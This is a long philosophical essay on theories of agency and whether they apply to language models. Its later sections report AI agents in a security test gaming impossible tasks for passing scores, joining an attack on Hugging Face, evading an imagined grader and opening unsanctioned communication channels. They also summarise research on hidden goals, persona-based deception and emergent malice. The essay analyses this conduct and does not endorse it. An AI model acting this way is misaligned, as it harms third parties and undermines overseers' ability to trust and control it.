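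It is also unclear what the worm would be maximising. It ate from both streams, but it should have stayed in the denser one if it wanted as much food as possible. Growth does not explain the choices either, because the two foods support similar growth rates, 0.50 and 0.43 per day. The worm may benefit from a mixed diet or from sampling the other side in case something better appears. It may also be unable to stop its head from swinging, in which case part of its apparent preference for variety comes from the way it moves.

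Katzen and colleagues conclude that a far simpler nervous system can maximise utility than had been demonstrated before, and that consistent choice in the economist's sense does not imply reasoning. Both points seem right, and together they weaken the GARP test as evidence of agency. A toy that swings a nozzle between two streams and lingers in the denser one would also pass. Anyone who treats a GARP score as a sign of agency must either count the toy as an agent or require more than a passing score.

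The experiment does not show that any individual worm is consistent, either, because each worm faced only one combination of prices and so could not make inconsistent choices. Each person in the Dutch households, by contrast, made 25 decisions. In other experiments, *C. elegans* ranked pairs of smells mostly consistently, but with a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational behaviour in the worm to single sensory neurons.

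### What the animals had and the equations left out

Economists have to impose a spending limit on human subjects, but Katzen and colleagues did not need one because the worm's body already limits what it can eat. A worm has one mouth, so each swallow it takes in one stream is a swallow it cannot take in the other. The test depends on this trade-off. A system that could feed from both streams at once would not have to choose, and its behaviour would reveal no preference between them.

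Animals also have needs, which determine what counts as a reward. Burke and colleagues used thirsty mice because a mouse that has drunk its fill will not work for sugar water. Schultz and colleagues note that the value of a reward depends on the animal's internal state and past experience, but that in engineered systems "the equivalent of rewards and punishments are determined by design goals". In the equation, the reward r is a number received at each step. A backgammon program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss without needing either number.

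The formalism can represent needs, but it does not require them. A modeller can include thirst in the state s and make r depend on it, so that water is worth 1 to a thirsty mouse and 0 to a sated one. But the equation is equally valid for a learner with no needs, so the theory does not settle whether needs matter to agency. Feedback control has the same gap. The torpedo corrects its errors as well as any animal, but it has no interests that a miss could harm. Philosophers who think needs are essential to agency start from a different account of what living things do.

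Third, animals supplied a continuous history. A worm's preference for one food reflects what that worm has eaten, and Katzen and colleagues found that mutants with very little dopamine did not acquire the trained preference. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, describe foraging decisions as combining past experience with the animal's present surroundings and internal state. A temporal-difference learner retains only a set of stored values from its past. An engineer can copy those values into a second machine, which then has the preferences without the experiences that produced them, or restore last week's values and erase everything learned since. Nobody can do either to a mouse, so psychologists never had to decide whether the learner was the body or the values.

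The source of the reward may also matter. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer whom a current carries away from the shore with one who swims out to escape noisy children. Both move steadily away from the beach, but only the second acts as an agent, because the movement is directed mainly by a want inside the swimmer. Reinforcement learning fits neither case neatly. During training, a score chosen by the designer directs the program from outside, but the values it learns are inside the program and continue to direct its behaviour after the scoring stops.

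## Why definitions of agency have not converged as definitions of computation did

Researchers have proposed many definitions of an agent that one could apply to a trained game program. A large number date from the 1990s, when more researchers began to study the mind by building robots. An AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors", a definition that includes thermostats. Others required the system to have goals or an agenda of its own. *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that collects these attempts, criticizes most of them for relying on words like "perception", "action" and "goal", which need defining just as much.

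Four later or more careful proposals specify what an investigator should look for. Two require comparing ways of explaining behaviour, the third requires experiments, and the fourth requires examining how the system is organised.

### Which explanation of the behaviour works best

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started from how people predict things. Someone playing a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program if she knew it. In practice she assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expects it to move sensibly. If she attacks its queen with a pawn, she expects it to move the queen. Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well, and other theorists have used this as a definition of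 an agent.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about someone's insides that others can guess. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett's definition has something of both, because whether a prediction succeeds is objective, but how useful the intentional stance is also depends on who is predicting and what else they know.

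Dennett left open how much better the intentional stance must do than its rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They take a record of a system's inputs and outputs and consider two explanations. If the system is a device, it reacts to each situation according to a fixed table, perhaps with some randomness. If it is an agent, it has a goal and mostly does what best achieves it. When both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

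P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the probability that a device would produce it, averaged over the possible tables. If A is 0.08 and D is 0.02, for example, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.8.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanation, a table set the triangle's next move based on the square in front and its last move. There are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. In the agent explanation, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was over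 900 times as likely as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also much more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. Reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal allowed, so a triangle whose goal was to run in circles would have counted as a device. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. It looked like a device when compared with agents that never change their goals, but like an agent when the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. They took the idea of switching from research on how people infer one another's goals, so humans supplied part of the standard even here. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the goals considered, and they call their probability subjective.

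### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper argues that a record of behaviour is not enough to identify an agent, because a system can do the best possible thing by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

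Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7

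If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would also change direction.

Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. It still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, as long as its choices make a difference. This suggests that it wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means.

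Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system. One assumption is that agents maximise expected utility, so the theory again relies on an idealised human chooser. Another is that no two agents have the same goal, so when a person and a robot assistant share one, the procedure identifies them as a single agent. The experiments do not solve this problem of the *unit of agency*, the thing to which we ascribe goals and actions.

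### Whether the system keeps itself going

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help, be an active source of its interactions with them, and act by its own norms, so that it can fail by its own standard.

For Barandiaran and colleagues, a system is an active source if it sometimes alters the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. It doesn't have to supply the energy. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, and gravity supplies most of the energy in both cases, but only the diver brought the fall about by changing their own situation. A gliding bird likewise lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements.

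A living cell illustrates all three requirements. Its chemical reactions produce the catalysts and the membrane that keep them going. Each process in this network depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network is therefore an individual whether or not anybody treats it as one. Since some conditions sustain the network and others destroy it, things can go well or badly for the cell. On this definition, an agent is a self-maintaining network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help maintain it.

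Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes need not be chemical. Patterns of brain activity or social habits might sustain one another in the same way, so being alive is enough for agency but not necessary. They also apply the definition to particular interactions as well as to whole creatures. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the mother is the agent, even though the kitten benefits.

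### Five cases

The table applies each definition to the same five systems. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from the definition or from a similar example but that the theorists did not state.

| | Ascribing beliefs and desires predicts it well | More likely an agent than a device | Would adapt if its actions had other effects | Maintains itself and acts by its own norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
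| Thermostat | barely | borderline | no, but yes together with its designers | no (inferred) |
| Bacterium | yes (inferred) | borderline (inferred) | unclear (inferred) | yes |
| Person | yes | yes (inferred) | yes | yes |
| Chess program | yes | yes (inferred) | usually no, but yes together with its makers (inferred) | no (inferred) |
| Chatbot | yes (inferred) | probably (inferred) | unclear (inferred) | no (inferred) |

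Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact to which one can take the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge", because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat would work as before and make a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, the thermostat should not count as an agent, since the householder chooses the temperature and the thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence.

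The bacterium is the clearest agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' list of examples, provided that its swimming depends on its metabolism. It is harder to classify by the other definitions. We can predict where it will go by supposing that it wants food, but we can do nearly as well with a short rule, such as "keep going while the concentration rises, otherwise turn". If we made its swimming carry it away from food, a single cell probably could not relearn how to swim, though its descendants might evolve to. But a cell that responds to how well it is feeding might stop pursuing a chemical that no longer nourished it, which would count towards its being an agent on Kenton and colleagues' test.

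The chess computer is one of Dennett's standard examples. Orseau and colleagues use a similar one, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. A mechanical description of that part would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, although the process that trained it is. For example, a finished chess program would keep trying to checkmate its opponent even if the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, unless it could consult the new rules. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside, such as winning at chess.

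None of these theorists said whether chatbots are agents. Users predict a chatbot's replies quite well by supposing that it wants to answer their questions. It is less clear what should count as adapting, because a chatbot's trained weights stay fixed during a conversation but its behaviour may change when a user explains that circumstances have changed. A chatbot does not maintain itself in anything like the way a cell does.

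The four definitions agree only about the person.

### Agency relative to a frame

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from what one counts as part of the system, such as whether a thermostat's designers are included. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every verdict about agency depends on such choices. It uses four properties adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that an observer has to make a choice in advance to judge each property, and it calls the full set of these choices a *reference frame*.

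We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. When a person uses a stick to feel their way, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we can draw the boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. Some of the quantities that researchers calculate for the program, including its best policy, depend on this choice.

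Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own procedure. If a model includes the mouse's position but leaves out its decision, the procedure can label the position as the decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the method's special variables, which represent the mechanisms behind ordinary events, such as the mouse's rule for choosing. Nothing in the method determines which variables these are, and a researcher can write essentially the same model with or without them. The procedure finds an agent in only one of the two versions of the mouse example.

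Goals are too easy to attribute. We can credit a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of doing so, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically, because if a reward function always gives zero, every action is equally good and any behaviour is optimal. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, like a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's requirement that the goal be useful for prediction.

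The term "adaptation" is also ambiguous. When a program uses a fixed rule to choose an action for each input, it adapts if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and have not proved it formally. People do seem to have to make these choices, but it is much less clear that the choices are arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists do not conclude that speed is a matter of taste, because they can convert measurements from one frame to another. No such conversion exists for agency. Still, "does the thermostat adapt?" and "would its designers have adapted it?" are different questions, and each has a definite answer.

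Barandiaran and colleagues had already given a reason to resist the argument about boundaries. If every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, and the observer is itself an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that some things must draw their own boundaries, as a cell does by making its membrane. This does not completely refute Abel and colleagues, since an observer could be a measuring procedure rather than an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open whether tools belong to the agent, and concede that the modeller often decides whether a change counts as an agent altering its situation or just as one more interaction.

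### Is agency a fact about organisms?

Biologists have a related dispute over whether agency is a property that investigators could discover in an organism or only a convenient way to describe it. Those who think it is a real property can point out, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, that an organism can fail to find food and die, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. On their view, the norm that the organism failed to meet comes from how the organism is built, so the norm existed before any biologist described it.

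Sceptics can reply that this adds nothing to the biology. They would explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar by describing its receptors, the signals inside the cell and the motors that turn its flagella, and they would use natural selection to explain why cells have this equipment. No experiment seems to require the claim that the cell is an agent. We also risk attributing an observer's point of view to the organism. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves point out that we see the bacterium climb a gradient in space, but from its own perspective only one quantity rises and falls over time.

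*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that explaining behavior by wants can still be useful. An animal may seek food in many different ways, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. The explanation that it wants food and does what it thinks will get it covers exactly these episodes, and no single chemical explanation does. Without that description, we would miss what the episodes have in common and could not make some of our predictions.

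The argument is persuasive for a fox, which can find food by digging, stalking or raiding a dustbin. It offers much less support for calling every living cell an agent, because a bacterium uses largely the same machinery each time it swims towards sugar. It also does not show that agency is a real property, since grouping the episodes together may be useful only to people who want to predict animals.

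### What the logicians had in common

Church's lambda expressions and Turing's machines look very different, but both compute functions of whole numbers. Turing could therefore ask whether they compute the same functions, and he proved that they do. Definitions of agency have no common output like this to compare. Orseau and colleagues apply their calculation to a record of behaviour, Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to the results of experiments, and Barandiaran and colleagues set conditions on how a system's parts sustain one another.

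The definitions disagree about which systems are agents. Suppose that a real mouse and a clockwork mouse both go right on every trial while the cheese is usually on the right. Their records are identical, so Orseau and colleagues' formula assigns both the same probability of being an agent. If we then move the cheese to the left, only the real mouse learns to go left, so only the real mouse is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A battery-powered robot that learns exactly as the real mouse does would also be an agent by that definition. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would still include only the real mouse, because the robot does not maintain itself. Since the definitions disagree about these cases, no proof can show that they are equivalent.

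The logicians of the 1930s also shared a problem. They needed a definition of an effective procedure that was good enough to settle Hilbert's question. Theorists of agency want definitions for different purposes. Kenton and colleagues want to avoid mistakes in judging whether AI systems are safe. They discuss a proposed recommender system that chooses content by predicting clicks from a model of the user. One of them, Tom Everitt, had judged this design safe in an earlier paper with other colleagues because it seemed to have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that if developers build the model from data about how users react to recommendations, the system may adapt to the ways in which it changes opinions. This result is useful for judging safety, but it does not help someone studying the origin of life, which is closer to what interests Barandiaran and colleagues.

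*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agents for yet another purpose, the design of computer systems. It recommends treating the agent as a basic unit of design, with a lifecycle, a budget, a defined authority and provisions for oversight. It warns that if developers record an agent's authority only implicitly, in the text of its instructions, that habit will become part of the standard tools and be hard to change later. Engineers could adopt this definition and build systems to fit it without deciding whether a bacterium is an agent.

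Theorists also disagree about which things are clearly agents, beyond people and some animals. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take intentional human action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes intentional action as the standard conception, but adds that beings incapable of it also seem to be agents. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Helen Steward holds that most, if not all, animals are agents and that agency cannot exist in a fully determined world. Most others who think agency is incompatible with determinism have only human agency in mind.

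Theorists also disagree about whether groups of people are agents. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares definitions based on intention with those of the enactivists, who explain the mind through the self-maintaining activity of living things. The enactivist view is close to that of Barandiaran and colleagues. She argues that only the enactivist approach can show that a group, or a person combined with a machine, is an autonomous agent. A theorist who is already sure whether companies are agents therefore has a reason to prefer one approach to the other.

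### Could agency be where computation was before 1936?

The best defense of a general theory of agency is that nobody could have predicted the 1936 agreement on computation either. In 1935, Gödel still found Church's definition thoroughly unsatisfactory and had no finished alternative. People had calculated for thousands of years without a precise account of calculation, yet the concept turned out to have a precise core. Agency could have one too, even if people disagree about borderline cases such as thermostats.

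All four definitions also connect what an agent does, in some way, with what its actions achieve. Kenton and colleagues consider their definition fully consistent with decision theory, and either an alternative to or an elaboration of Dennett's intentional stance and the feedback theory of purpose. If it is an elaboration, some of the rival definitions may be less and more precise versions of the same idea.

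The reply does show that the present disagreement is weak evidence against a core. But agency is in a worse position now than computation was in 1935. Before anyone had defined calculation, people could already tell whether a clerk had done a long division correctly, and they would have rejected any definition that left long division out. Theorists with rival definitions of agency disagree even about familiar cases such as bacteria and chess programs, and they cannot settle the disagreement by checking an answer, as they could with long division. Barandiaran and colleagues say that with an ideal definition, one could take a model whose variables have no labels and almost automatically find the system's boundary, its norms and whether it is acting as an agent. They say that their own definition is not yet complete.

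Agreeing that people are agents does not help much in choosing between definitions, because people have every feature that the definitions single out. A person has beliefs and desires, adapts when actions have new effects, and stays alive by eating. Turing's clerk had many features too, but his job determined which of them mattered. A theorist of agency has to find out which features matter by studying systems that have only some of them, such as a bacterium that maintains itself but learns little, or a chess program that plays brilliantly but does not maintain itself. Theorists could also try to prove that some of the features must occur together, for example that anything able to keep itself going in a sufficiently changeable world must also adapt when its actions have new effects. Such a proof would bring two of the definitions closer together, at least for systems in such a world.

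## Whether language models resemble the agents the theories were drawn from

Language models have some of the features that rival definitions of agency emphasize, but not others. How closely they resemble people and animals depends on whether a model is answering one question or working on a task for days, and on what we count as the agent.

### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Training changes the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that piece. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the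 error falls from about 0.69 to 0.11. To produce new text, a program picks a piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again.

Predicting text well can take a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", which a model can continue reliably only if it can multiply. In a story it also uses as an example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

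A model with only this training, called a base model, can already serve as a rough assistant. In 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer. Developers now also train the model on such conversations, a stage they call post-training. They adjust the weights to make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from people's judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

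To turn the model into a language-model agent, engineers run it in a loop with an ordinary program. Suppose a user wants a fault in some software repaired:

1. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, for example one that opens files and one that runs tests.
2. The model writes a request to open a particular file.
3. The program opens the file and adds its contents to the text.
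4. The model takes in the longer text and writes its next request.

This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the task's budget runs out. The weights normally stay the same throughout. Everything the agent has found out about the task is in the text or in files it has written.

### Five features of a living agent

Tools make the boundary of a language-model agent harder to draw than that of an animal or a person. A mouse's skin separates it from its surroundings, and its body maintains the skin. A language-model agent consists of weights on a company's computers, a growing text, some tools and perhaps a file of notes, and engineers decide how these fit together. Theorists already disagree about whether a stick is part of the person who feels their way with it, but a person who loses the stick still remembers where they were going, whereas an agent loses everything specific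 to its task if its text and notes are deleted.

Memory is also divided differently in language models than in animals. A mouse has a single history, while a language model has what training left in its weights, which every copy shares, and the current text, which only one copy has. Completing a task normally leaves no trace in the weights, though an agent can keep notes and consult them the next day. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train on the records of thousands of attempts, which changes how all later copies behave. Those copies do not remember the attempts, so they are more like animals that inherit a disposition than animals that recall an event.

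Language models differ most from humans and animals in their needs. *Agency in Humans and AI* points out that even the earliest agents must have been able to get what they needed to survive and reproduce. A language-model agent gets its electricity whether or not its work goes well. It may have a limited budget, which agents do plan around, but finishing the task usually ends the run, whereas for an animal, success and staying alive mostly go together. Reinforcement learning does not give the model a need either, because the reward only changes the weights during training, and nobody calculates it in ordinary use.

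Language models differ less from people and other animals in where their goals come from than they seem to. AI systems mostly get their goals from the people operating them and choose only how to pursue them, as a driverless car works out the route to a destination its passenger names. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, people and other animals also form and revise their ultimate goals. But nobody chooses to be hungry, and employees spend much of the day on goals that someone else set. A language-model agent can also acquire aims its user never stated. For example, training that rewards passing a check may leave it with a tendency to pass the check by any available means, including ones the user would forbid.

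Tools and reinforcement learning have done the most to narrow the gap between language models and animals in perception and action. A model that answers a single question gets almost no feedback, but one that uses tools can see the result of each action and adjust, as Tomasello's early vertebrates did. It still perceives only what its tools return, and may miss changes that happen while it is writing. Animals learn largely by acting, since each action tests an expectation, while a base model learns from records of what people did. Reinforcement learning then lets the model learn from the results of its own attempts.

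How much these differences matter depends on the list of features used. *Agency in Humans and AI* describes agents by how far they have each of seven capacities: representing their surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle but cannot plan, ranks low on this list, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A good language-model agent would rank well above both in planning. But the list leaves out needs and a self-made boundary, and in these the larva is far ahead of the other two.

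### Weights, copies, characters and groups

A mouse has one body, one brain and one history, so a theorist who says "the mouse wants cheese" does not have to say which of these wants it. With a language model, the *unit of agency* could be the weights, one running copy, the character the copy produces, or a group of copies working together.

This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing agents on computer-security tasks. It meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing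 score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that its AI agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, which is a reason to treat the weights as the agent. The copies understood terse messages that the investigators expected to require more context. They also shared mistakes. They had read a paper describing the test and believed that a grader would search their records for signs of cheating, so hundreds of them worked on ways around a check that OpenAI had never installed. Blanch's human computers had shared errors in the same way.

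But the copies did not all pursue the same goal. One refused to take part in the attack, which it recognised as malicious, although it very probably had the same weights as most of the attackers. Others complained when another instance overwrote their work or ignored a request to wait. If the weights are the agent, then one agent argued with itself and both joined and refused the same attack. It seems better to say that the weights give the copies shared dispositions, and that each copy's behaviour also depends on its task and what it has read.

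Much of the evidence fits the view that the agent is the running copy. Agents took names, often from their tasks, and METR found that a name usually referred to one consistent agent. After one accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to use cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Some also put their own tasks first. One agent had set up an experiment that would have sent information back to the others after it finished, but removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

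Other events are hard to describe copy by copy. The agent that started the main message board met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It gave the newer agent its notes and handed over the research. The newer agent called the first its predecessor and later organised hundreds of others. The project's records on the board also outlasted the agents' own memories. When a technical reset returned one agent to an earlier state, it lost its recent memory, but its messages were still on the board. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures the first set had invented.

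Which actions were rational also depends on whether the individual or the group is treated as the agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Suppose such an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it values only its own pass, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and gets nothing, so under expected utility theory it should refuse. If the group is the agent, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains 300 · 0.01 = 3, so it should accept. Even before considering what the agents want, a record of such choices could look coherent or incoherent depending on the unit chosen.

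The agents reasoned in both ways. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, partly because it thought its chances were already close to zero. Another was reluctant to give up its budget but decided that the benefit to many others was worth more. METR noticed no agents that relied on the others' work while contributing nothing. Nobody knows yet how much of this came from training, though one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings.

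The group was at best a loosely unified agent. It had a shared aim, divided the work and reached results that METR thinks even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But some agents ignored requests to hold off, and one gave the rest about forty seconds to veto a risky step before going ahead. *Agency in Humans and AI* allows that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent. The July group is plausibly such a case, in which individual copies made some of the decisions and the group carried out the larger projects.

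One copy of a model can produce several characters. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, imagine a model that has learned two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to produce a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. The user is deceived either way, but in the second case no character is lying, so someone who examined only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

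Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the character, and they do not know which is right. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature wearing the character as a mask, with goals that it could one day pursue openly. On a view in between, a simple mechanism chooses among characters. For instance, a model trained to keep users talking might switch characters until it found one the user liked, even if no character had the goal of keeping anyone talking.

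### The case against people and animals as models

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that most AI safety theorists were wrong to picture an advanced AI as an agent with a goal. janus thought a model trained to predict text was more like the laws of physics, which determine what happens next whatever objects are present. The characters in a text may want things, but the model will continue a detective's lines as readily as a murderer's. On this account, a theory drawn from people may apply to the characters but not to the system that produces them.

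Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and keeps it in mind while answering. A chatbot's answers can look like the result of the same fixed intention even if it has not settled on an object. If we ask it to reveal the object, then go back to the same point and ask again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

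Later systems weaken both arguments without refuting them. An agent that keeps notes can write the object down before the game starts, which fixes it for the rest of the run. An experiment by Marks and colleagues also suggests that post-training has made finished models more than neutral predictors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in the user's voice that said a coin toss would decide its next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model, tested on fifty versions of this text, typically gave the two results about equal chances, as a neutral predictor would.

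This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the assistant's preferences affect text that is supposed to come from someone else. Other observations are evidence against an agent hidden behind the assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though the request were a line in a computer file. They report that outside conversations, finished models mostly behave like base models and show no sign of pursuing goals of their own.

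Barandiaran and Almendros objected on different grounds in 2024. In their view, an agent must be a self-maintaining individual with its own norms. They concluded that a language model does not produce or sustain itself, does not generate its own norms, and is only partly the source of its interactions, since it mostly waits for a user. The July agents' behavior undermines the last point, because they worked for days without a person prompting them and opened a communication channel that nobody had asked for. The other two points still stand. The agents saved their notes in case of a reset, but engineers kept the machines running, and the agents succeeded or failed by a test score that other people had designed.

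The objection is strong against the claim that language-model agents have interests, because nothing in the incident suggests that a failed run harmed the agent in the way starvation harms a mouse. It is a weaker reason not to call them agents at all. Someone who denies that the July agents were agents still has to explain how they divided up work, held back from some actions and changed plans when a method failed, and the most convenient explanation refers to goals and beliefs.

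### Human characters in a machine

If a language model simulates people, a theory of people should help predict what it simulates. Marks and colleagues build on this general idea, which they credit to janus, Shanahan and others, in their *persona selection model*. In their account, a base model learns to produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. We can then predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what such a character would do, even though the model's internal workings are nothing like a brain.

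The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a character has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious, and that malicious characters slip flaws into code half the time while helpful ones do so 1 per cent of the time. After one flawed answer, the chance that the character is malicious is:

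(0.01 · 0.5) / (0.01 · 0.5 + 0.99 · 0.01) ≈ 0.34

Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and that both kinds of character would comply. The same answer is then no evidence for either character, so the chance stays at 1 per cent. When researchers changed the requests in this way, the model no longer became broadly malicious. The calculation is only an analogy, though. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to say that post-training only updates the chances of different characters.

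Evidence from inside the models also supports this account. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters and places it close to helpful human professionals. The pattern already existed in the base models. Such findings may overstate the support for the account, because researchers may find it easier to interpret the patterns a model acquired from human text than those it acquired later.

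Developers also encourage the resemblance. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the work, says the company does train Claude to respond warmly, so a warm reply is poor evidence that people are the right exemplar. Strange behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train is better evidence. For example, a Claude model running a small shop promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might well say that.

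Models also make mistakes that are not at all human. Some with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that an author who believes water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, so the error comes from the model and not from the character. That may be right, but it makes the account hard to test, because human behaviour would support it and inhuman behaviour would count as a poor performance of a human character.

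An assistant that knows it is an AI can also model itself on nonhuman characters, such as fictional robots. In one test, researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about hiding its secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues recommend adding better role models to the training text, especially for traits that few people or fictional characters have, such as the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself.

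People may also become less useful as models if reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. Networks have learned chess and Go from only their own games, and whatever agency they have does not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues did not find their account any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become less useful. For example, a human character might be of little use in a system that ran hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

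### How people come to care about things

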